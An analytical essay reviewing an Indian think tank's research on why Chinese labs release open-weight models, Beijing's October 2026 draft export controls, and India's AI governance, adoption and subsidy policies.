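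Some of these explanations rest on conflicting assumptions. If training is cheap, labs can give models away without state money, so state capital matters as an explanation only if training is expensive. Releasing models for prestige implies a deliberate strategy, which the overinvestment explanation does not require. The authors reconcile these explanations by suggesting that efficiency reduces the cost and subsidies cover the rest, and that Beijing took advantage of a trend it had not started.

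They conclude that open release is "overdetermined", meaning it has more reasons behind it than it needs, and is therefore durable. This conflates a lab's decision to publish its weights with the state's decision to let it. A lab's commercial reasons to publish, however many there are, do not oblige the commerce ministry to allow it.

### Do Chinese labs lack the chips to serve users?

Amit Kumar proposed a different explanation in The Hindu on 30 July 2026. A lab can accumulate the chips it needs for training over time, if necessary through the grey market. Serving users, or inference, requires computing continuously, and more of it with every customer. American chip controls leave Chinese labs short of computing for inference, so on this view they publish their weights and let others run the models.

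Kotasthane and colleagues accept the distinction but reject the conclusion. They say that Chinese cloud providers have too much inference capacity and that older chips can handle ordinary queries. They also point out that Alibaba, which has the largest cloud in China, releases the most open models, while smaller companies with fewer chips have often tried to keep theirs closed. If scarcity drove openness, the companies with fewer chips would be expected to release more. Meta also opened its models in the United States, where no export control limited its chips.

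The evidence for overcapacity is thin. The source cited for it dates from June 2025, and the same passage mentions that cloud providers have been under pressure to raise their prices for AI computing, which would be odd in a glut. In July 2026 Moonshot, a leading Chinese lab, stopped taking new subscriptions for Kimi K3 because it lacked the capacity to serve them, though machines may have been idle elsewhere in China.

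Even so, the halt does not show that scarcity made Moonshot open its models, because the company had released K2's weights a year earlier. It kept to this practice with K3, announcing the model on 16 July and releasing the weights on 27 July (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). A shortage would still reduce what a lab loses by releasing weights, since others would be serving customers it had to turn away.

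The comparison with Alibaba is the better of the two replies, but it works only against scarcity as a general explanation. Alibaba earns money from its cloud when people use Qwen, so its behaviour does little to explain why a start-up without a cloud business publishes weights. For Moonshot, scarcity probably matters more than the paper's phrase "at most, a secondary factor" suggests.

### Loops and thresholds

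To predict when openness might end, the authors combined their explanations in a causal loop diagram, which they generated with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8. It has four reinforcing loops:

- Published models reduce the research costs of every lab, which makes further releases cheaper.
- Good open models push down the prices of closed ones, which drives more labs to open theirs.
- Developers who adopt a free model rent cloud capacity to run it, and the revenue pays for the next model.
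- Models used in Chinese factories and logistics generate data that improves later models. This is the slowest loop, but competitors cannot copy the data.

Two balancing loops work against these. In the first, the price war uses up capital and weaker labs close, which leaves the survivors under less pressure to give their models away. In the second, as Chinese models spread abroad, officials have more reason to restrict them, whether for security, for diplomatic leverage or to let the surviving companies charge more. In August 2026 the authors judged that neither loop was yet strong enough to reverse the trend.

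They named three thresholds that China would have to cross, roughly in sequence, before it would be rational to restrict its models. First, the industry must consolidate into five to eight large companies, because "Beijing can coordinate five firms; it cannot coordinate seven hundred". This was under way, and American chip controls may speed it up by raising the cost of training and pushing out poorly funded labs. Second, foreign developers must depend so heavily on Chinese clouds that they would stay and pay if China stopped releasing free models. About 40% of new derivative language models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face build on Qwen, but the authors rightly do not count this as lock-in, which they expected to take another 12 to 18 months. Third, American labs must have lost most of their pricing power, with open models from other countries keeping prices down. That had not happened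 either.

A restriction would then give China leverage only if others were slow to replace its models. If American or European labs matched them within months, China would lose users without gaining leverage. If it took 12 to 18 months, China could bargain with countries that had built their AI systems on its models.

### Two forecasts

On 23 July, two weeks before the paper appeared, Kotasthane (2026) predicted in *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won't Last* that the Chinese Communist Party would impose export controls on frontier open-weight models before 1 January 2028. He called the prediction falsifiable and listed the forms the controls might take. He argued that openness suits a country that is catching up, and that open weights threaten the party's control of information because a model running outside China will answer questions about Tiananmen Square. Not every model will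 do so, however. The American company Perplexity had to retrain R1 in 2025 to remove censorship from the weights themselves.

The August paper put the most likely start of "graduated restriction" in late 2028, almost a year after Kotasthane's deadline. He repeated the later date, without mentioning his own deadline, in *#356 When Will China Block Its Open-weight Models?*, an issue of the newsletter he writes with a co-author who signs as RSJ. It is hard to expect controls by the end of 2027 and also think they are most likely to begin in late 2028.

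Officials were already discussing restrictions when Kotasthane made the first forecast. On 18 July, Tan (2026) mentioned reports of such talks in *China wants the world to use its AI*. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* dates the talks to June and describes options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Kotasthane therefore deserves only modest credit for foreseeing some kind of control. The later date is also harder to understand, because the August paper cites one of these reports.

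### The proposal of 16 October

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the country's list of export restrictions. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26.

*DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (Stan, 2026) summarises details of the AI rules published by Yuyuan Tantian, a state-affiliated social media account. The criteria for large models are training compute above 10²⁶ operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability among the top ten in the world. Companies could not export a model trained on what China classes as "core data", and models trained on "important data" would face restrictions whatever their size. The rules would also ban the export of agents built mainly for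 defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work.

The exemptions are wide. Foreigners could still use any Chinese model through an API, a website or an app. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the controls would not cover technology that is already public, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. But the exemption for public technology does not clearly cover the first release of a powerful new model's weights, so the developer might need a licence.

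Only part of this took effect at once. Exporters have had to register certain transfers of technology abroad since 16 October, but the new list was a draft, with final rules to follow a public consultation that ran until 15 November. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese AI company, MiniMax, had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that people abroad could already use DeepSeek's models, and that the approval concerned the transfer of the technology itself.

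Registration is a restriction only if officials can refuse it. If a company only has to file a form, it is just informing the state. The statement that the two companies "obtained" rights suggests something closer to permission. But both finished registering within six days, and no refusal is known, so registration is not yet much of an obstacle. Kotasthane did not include it among the forms of control in his forecast, which the draft list matches much better.

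| Form of control in Kotasthane's forecast | The October draft |
|---|---|
| Licensing requirement | Yes, simplified for open-source exports |
| Parameter threshold | Yes, 2 trillion |
| End-use restriction | Yes, for some agents |
| Delayed release | None proposed |

Kotasthane's July forecast will have come true if the ministries adopt the list with these provisions before 2028 and apply it to new open-weight models. Registration alone would not be enough. The August forecast looks worse, because if the list is adopted soon, graduated restriction will start well over a year before the predicted date. That forecast was better on the form of the restrictions, predicting thresholds for the most capable models, with smaller ones still free and APIs still available. It also suggested privileged access for WAICO members, but there is no sign of this in the draft.

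### What the early date means for the thresholds

The authors say that China had crossed none of the three thresholds in August. One could defend the model by saying that Beijing has so far only prepared to restrict exports. Catherine Thorbecke takes a similar view in her Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026). She thinks Beijing is not cutting off the supply but making clear that it can. However, a licence requirement for the strongest models is the kind of graduated step that the authors predicted for late 2028. If only an actual refusal counts, the model becomes much harder to test.

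More likely, the thresholds measure the wrong things. They concern market structure and commercial advantage, while the commerce ministry spoke of national security and of AI that can write and modify malicious software. The paper includes security in one of its balancing loops, but none of the thresholds depends on how dangerous a model is. None depends on whether Chinese labs have caught up either, although Yang had said that openness was a strategy for laggards. The proposed top-ten criterion follows his logic fairly closely.

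The model also overestimated the harm restriction would do. The authors thought an early restriction would drive developers away and cut Alibaba's cloud revenue, but Beijing could control the weights and exempt APIs, so that companies could still sell access. Similarly, registration lets the state supervise hundreds of labs without waiting for most of them to fail.

Their comparison with solar power needs a similar correction. They noted that China never restricted exports of solar panels, because its manufacturers profit from selling as many as possible. But the October draft covers 12 solar technologies. China can keep selling panels while restricting knowledge of how to make them, and its treatment of AI services and model weights follows the same pattern.

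### "A switch, not a wall"

The programme's researchers responded quickly. Reddy published an analysis on 18 October, and two days later called the order "a switch, not a wall" in The Indian Express. The phrase fits a system that lets DeepSeek through within a week but would let officials stop the next release. It fits the registration requirement better than the draft list, which contains outright bans.

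The title of Arindam Goswami's 27 October post for the Takshashila Institution, "You cannot embargo a download", is true of weights that people already have, because anyone can make copies that nobody can recall. It is less true of the next model because, as Kotasthane and colleagues had observed in August, the lab decides at release what to withhold, and a government that controls the release doesn't need to track down copies. On 18 November Goswami advised readers to ignore the list and watch the registration requirement. That is sensible, since the requirement already binds companies, but the list would determine which models need a licence.

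### Free models and dependence

Free Chinese models are an obvious gain for India, a consumer-integrator. The August paper cites a Nikkei Asia report that Indian companies are switching to them, and one investor's remark that start-ups are cutting costs by "an order of magnitude". The authors repeat Kotasthane's earlier advice to draw on models from several countries, and want India to get better at building applications, working with data, designing chips that run models on local devices, and adapting models to particular fields. If China stopped releasing its best models, they expect labs elsewhere to take over, but say they cannot predict how soon.

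Sharma objects that free models create dependence too. She compares them to Huawei's telecom business and argues that China gives away the weights to sell everything around them. In *Distillation Under TRUST*, Thakker (2026) treats the spread of Chinese open models as a vulnerability that India shares with the United States, and proposes a joint "distillation corridor" to compete with them. The corridor could give India another source of models, which Kotasthane and colleagues would welcome, but it would depend on American consent.

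The opinion piece *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that a Chinese model running on Indian hardware may leave India more sovereign than an American model accessed through an API. When an Indian bank uses Claude or ChatGPT, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query. If the bank instead downloads a Chinese model's weights, nobody in Beijing can switch them off.

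Sharma's objection is therefore strongest where Indian companies also rent Chinese cloud services. It is weaker, but still applies, where they run the models themselves. A downloaded model keeps working but soon falls behind newer ones, and a company that has adapted it must repeat that work, and perhaps rewrite software, to switch to another. The October draft would make this problem worse because it controls the transfer of weights, on which the programme's advice relies, but exempts API access, which leaves users most dependent on the supplier. An Indian company might have to wait for a Chinese licence to run the newest Chinese model on its own machines, but could use the same model at once by sending its data to the developer's servers.

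## How India should govern and adopt AI

Indian officials must decide how people may use AI and what the state should fund, whichever foreign models reach the country. The programme has advised on both questions since 2023, consistently favouring competitive markets, open technology, and light regulation, with stricter rules for applications that could do serious harm. It was slower to consider that the most capable models might be dangerous wherever they run.

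### Market power as the main risk

The Takshashila Institution's *Rebooting AI in India*, from March 2023, opened with the complaint that India had contributed little to AI beyond "exporting our best brains". It proposed BharatAI, a privately funded company that would work only on fundamental research problems. By November the programme had shifted its focus from research to markets. In *A Pathway to AI Governance*, Reddy, Pai and colleagues (2023) divided the AI supply chain into data, computation, models and applications, and examined what kept new entrants out of each.

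The programme's researchers worried most about companies that control several stages of AI production. Google designs its own chips, holds data that nobody else has, runs a cloud service, trains models and builds them into Android. A start-up has to buy some of these inputs from companies it competes with. The researchers wanted a data marketplace in which individuals own their personal data and decide who uses it. They also wanted action against monopolistic cloud providers, and domestic computing capacity where national security requires it. They asked governments to support open-source models and to regulate applications according to risk.

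A margin note headed "AI Hype and Doomerism" accused Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of hyping speculative existential threats. It agreed with experts who saw the real risks as concentrated market power and a lack of accountability. The suspicion had some basis, since strict rules can protect companies that already comply with them. But a warning can be true even if the company giving it stands to benefit, and scientists with no such interest were saying similar things.

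Reddy (2024) reported in *Building the Yard* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 65% of the world cloud market, and Nvidia more than 90% of the GPU market. India had 16% of the global AI workforce, but over 80% of its best researchers moved abroad. He concluded that Indian companies would struggle to build world-class models but could compete in applications. He wanted competition regulators to watch for restrictive contracts and high switching costs, and developers to follow a risk management framework like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's.

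Competition makes AI harder to regulate, as Reddy (2026) later acknowledged in *Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety*. When capable models become a commodity, thousands of organisations deploy them, and regulators can no longer focus on a few large companies. Open-source models, which the 2023 paper recommended that governments support, spread in this way.

### Scoring governments, and eleven predictions

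The programme now reviews AI governance every year. In *State of AI Governance, 2025*, Goswami, Reddy and colleagues (2026) scored the United States, the European Union, China and India from 0 to 10 on five criteria: transparency and accountability, promotion of innovation, geopolitical considerations, societal well-being, and the state's capacity to govern. They concluded that every major power put innovation ahead of accountability in 2025.

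The scores are the authors' judgements, and they admit "some subjectivity". They give reasons for each country's scores but no rule for choosing between a six and a seven. They declined to score companies because companies' approaches vary too much to measure, but that objection applies to countries too. The geopolitical criterion is also odd because it covers whether a state can secure the building blocks of AI and deny them to others. Chip export controls would therefore count in the United States' favour, even though Kotasthane thinks they have failed.

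The 2026 edition of the report is more useful as a check on the programme's foresight. It graded eleven predictions from *State of AI Governance, 2024* (Reddy, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), each made with a stated level of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Accurate | Partly accurate | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (5 predictions) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderate (6 predictions) | 4 | 2 | 0 |

The predictions made with high confidence did worse. Eleven predictions is a small sample, but nine of the fifteen new ones are marked "high". Several of the successes were also easy to predict, such as more investment in sovereign cloud infrastructure.

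The authors seem to have graded some of their predictions generously. They predicted that American chip restrictions on China would not escalate, because DeepSeek had made newer chips less relevant. Washington banned the H20 that same month and later relented, for what the authors call diplomatic and economic reasons. They still marked the prediction partly accurate. Another prediction, that the US AI Diffusion Framework would not stop leading models from coming out of China, became impossible to test after Washington repealed the framework.

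The one prediction that Takshashila marked wrong may have been right. It had expected the computing capacity of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, to go underused. As evidence that this was wrong, it cited the growing number of GPUs on offer and more than ₹1,200 crore (12 billion rupees) allocated to over 300 users. Those figures show that people applied for chips, but not how much they used them. Rhodium Group's finding of idle capacity suggests that the prediction was sound, although that finding covers more than the mission.

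Goswami and colleagues also write that American export controls "continue to limit" India's access to advanced chips. This contradicts the programme's conclusion after the framework's repeal. If that earlier conclusion is right, access to advanced chips isn't holding Indian AI back.

### Adoption, and what counts as a result

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Indian government described its policy in early 2026 as an "AI diffusion" strategy, meaning the deployment of AI applications across many sectors. In "Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion", which the Takshashila Institution published on 30 September, Reddy and Panicker argue that this should happen faster.

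Some surveys suggest that India is already ahead in adopting AI. In Deloitte's *Indian enterprises lead global peers in at-scale AI adoption across most functions* (2026), 40% of Indian respondents reported significant or full use of AI, against a global average of about 28%. Yadav (2026), in *The fable lesson*, cites a report that 41% of Indian workers use AI almost every day, compared with 26% in China and 19% in the United States. But Deloitte sells advice on adopting AI, and a survey of enterprises is weak evidence about farms, small workshops or district offices, where most of the gains from diffusion would have to occur.

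In the programme's narrower February forecast, Goswami and colleagues expected investors and the state to keep funding Indian applications and Indian-language models, but few people to use them. This is consistent with high overall AI use, because an office worker in Pune who relies on ChatGPT counts as an AI user without using an Indian model. Whose model the worker uses hardly matters for diffusion, but it matters a great deal for the government's spending on indigenous models.

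The programme and the government have identified several obstacles:

- Developers lack Indian data for training and adapting models. Goswami and colleagues call this a bottleneck and expect progress in digitising and annotating it. Reddy had already wanted the state to publish open datasets that represent India's population, and gave the government's Bhashini language project as an example.
- Companies are unsure what AI can do and what it will cost. The Government of India's *Economic Survey 2025-26* describes firms that want to take risks on AI but also want to avoid "being the ones who get it wrong".
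- Electricity limits data centres. The Takshashila Institution's *Impact Of The West Asian War On AI Development and Diffusion* (2026) argues that India could offer an alternative to the Gulf as a location, provided it lets private companies into the generation, transmission and distribution of power.

The last of these is only loosely connected to adoption. The programme predicts that foreign companies will use India's new tax holidays to build data centres there for clients around the world. Such a centre brings investment, but it can run at full capacity even if no Indian hospital uses AI. Goswami made the general point in the title of an October 2026 post, "AI infrastructure development is not the same as AI diffusion".

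Two weeks earlier, in The Indian Express, he had urged India to "stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results". The budget supports his complaint. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, cites Reddy's calculation that compute subsidies take more than 40% of the mission's ₹10,372 crore. On that basis, the ₹1,200 crore that counted against the programme's prediction was less than a third of the compute budget, almost two years into a five-year mission. Goswami is also first author on the report that treated GPUs and rupees allocated as evidence of success.

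Sahdev would move the money to data, arguing that competition makes computing cheaper every year without public help, whereas nobody else will collect speech and text in India's many languages. The case for funding data is stronger than the case against subsidising computing. By November Goswami was writing about a shortage of memory chips in India, so hardware may not be cheap in any given year. The subsidised computing rate of about ₹65 an hour has also already helped Indian teams train models.

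Judgements of India's AI policy depend heavily on the measure used, as the case of Sarvam AI shows. In November 2026 Sarvam, one of the companies that received subsidised chips, announced a service for running open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that a company with public support must answer for the technology it was meant to develop, but they would judge the policy by the depth of the industry around such companies. If the aim is Indian models, the new service looks like a retreat, but a government that wants more people using AI should probably welcome it.

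### Courts as a test case

Reddy wrote the programme's June 2026 advisory on draft regulations for AI in courts. Courts are a hard case for the principles he and his colleagues had set out in 2023. They borrowed an account of what makes a task difficult for the state from Vijay Kelkar and Ajay Shah, two writers on Indian public policy. It lists four factors: many transactions, room for discretion, high stakes for individuals, and some secrecy. Reddy and his colleagues thought AI could help with the first two, and Indian courts have both, since they handle an enormous number of cases and judges have wide discretion.

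The same paper warned that automating legal processes can weaken the transparency and accountability on which democratic legitimacy depends. Reddy also cited research that found predictions of who will reoffend were unfair because the training data under-represented some groups. A risk-based rule would therefore let courts use AI with few restrictions to translate documents or schedule hearings, but tightly restrict its use in decisions on bail or sentencing.

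The hard cases lie between these. For example, a tool that summarises a case file doesn't decide the case, but it may determine what the judge notices. Less discretion is also not always better. Discretion in a tax office creates opportunities for bribes, but a judge needs some discretion to fit the law to the defendant.

### The official guidelines

The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the government published in November 2025, are close to the programme's position. They rely on existing statutes and sectoral regulators, rather than a single AI law, to deal with harms, and on voluntary commitments from companies. One of their seven guiding principles is "Innovation over Restraint". A new AI Governance Group is to coordinate policy, and an AI Safety Institute to handle testing and standards. *AI Governance In South Asia*, from CeRAI, a research centre at IIT Madras, finds broadly similar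 approaches in Sri Lanka, Bangladesh, Nepal and Bhutan.

Goswami and colleagues support the general direction but point out that implementation relies on voluntary adoption and that enforcement has no dedicated funding. They also note that the new data protection rules give limited protection to personal data used in AI research. The 2023 proposal went much further and would let individuals own their data and set the terms of its use.

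The government has been firmer about content, and its amended IT rules require labels on AI-generated material. A company whose model treats loan applicants unfairly, by contrast, answers mainly to older laws and sectoral guidance. The programme had predicted this emphasis, expecting regulators to concentrate on content they considered harmful to the government or to Indian society.

Ash Center's *India the Olympics of AI* raises a broader objection to putting diffusion first, which is that wider access to AI does not settle how citizens will control their own government's use of it. The declaration from the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026 promised to democratise access among countries, a goal that authoritarian governments can endorse as easily as democratic ones. Reddy and colleagues warned of surveillance and the suppression of dissent in 2023, but their main remedies addressed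 companies, and competition among suppliers does little to restrain a government that buys from them.

### Dangerous models and international limits

The programme's dismissive view of severe risk became harder to hold in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Reddy called this a "focusing event", one that can push governments to act before harm accumulates, and noted that it had led some to consider pre-release oversight of models. Kotasthane has emphasised defence, and the programme's "How India should prepare for the Mythos era" likewise focuses on preparation.

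India can begin preparing without anyone's consent. But defenders also need good models to find the holes in Indian software before an attacker does. Anthropic cut off foreign users in June 2026, and Yadav writes that it did so on the US government's instructions. An Indian bank or power company could be exposed to kinds of attack that it lacks the tools to anticipate.

Kotasthane rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. As far as control is concerned, his argument is persuasive for models, because anyone can copy published weights, whereas a few suppliers can guard enrichment equipment. It is less persuasive for advanced chips, which a handful of companies make and which were the subject of Amodei's comparison. The difficulty of controlling models also does not show that the danger is small. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the ease of copying it would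 make it more dangerous.

Goswami states his preference in the title of his August 2026 Firstpost article, "Govern AI where it can actually hurt you". This approach suits lending and medical diagnosis, where an Indian regulator can find the organisation responsible. It is less useful against a criminal abroad who uses a foreign model to attack an Indian hospital, because nobody within the regulator's reach has deployed the model.

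That gap is the best reason for a country like India to want international limits. NatStrat argues that working towards rules against the misuse of AI is in India's interest, citing models that could help terrorists make chemical and biological weapons, and scientists' fears that future systems may be hard to control. It adds that India can demand responsible behaviour from the leading developers because India supplies them with customers, talent and data. A country that buys its models has no say in how developers train them but suffers the consequences if they go wrong. Being behind the frontier does not protect India from what others build there, though CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reports analysts' view that it makes adoption India's more immediate concern.

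The programme considers limits on AI unlikely. Reddy said so of the United States and China in The Indian Express on 25 September 2026, and his July essay explains why with a causal loop diagram. He starts from "creative insecurity", an idea Kotasthane used in his 2023 forecasts. Insecurity leads a government to fund AI, which raises its capability and makes its rival insecure. Insecurity also makes states unwilling to accept binding commitments, so agreements become weaker, nobody trusts them, and insecurity persists. In the only loop that pushes the other way, visible harm leads the public to demand regulation. That loop works slowly, and lobbying, which grows with investment, weakens it.

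As evidence, he describes a decline across the AI summits from Bletchley to Delhi, with "the two most capable states walking away in Paris". This is wrong about China, which signed the Paris declaration in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. Goswami and colleagues also wrongly list the EU among those that did not sign. China gave up little by signing, because the declaration was not binding, but only one of the two leading powers rejected this weak agreement.

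The larger difficulty is that insecurity can also produce agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals who feared each other, yet they signed a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and limits on strategic missiles in 1972. Verification was easier then, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot see what a data centre is training. The difficulty of verification is a good reason to doubt an early AI treaty, but it is not Reddy's reason, and better verification methods could remove it.

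Reddy does not treat the outcome as fixed. He says a focusing event or stronger monitoring could shorten the delay before regulation takes effect. Neither he nor Kotasthane says what limits India should support if the US and China became willing to discuss them, or how dangerous a model would have to be before India should want its release stopped. India can at least start monitoring on its own, and the planned AI Safety Institute is the obvious place to do it.
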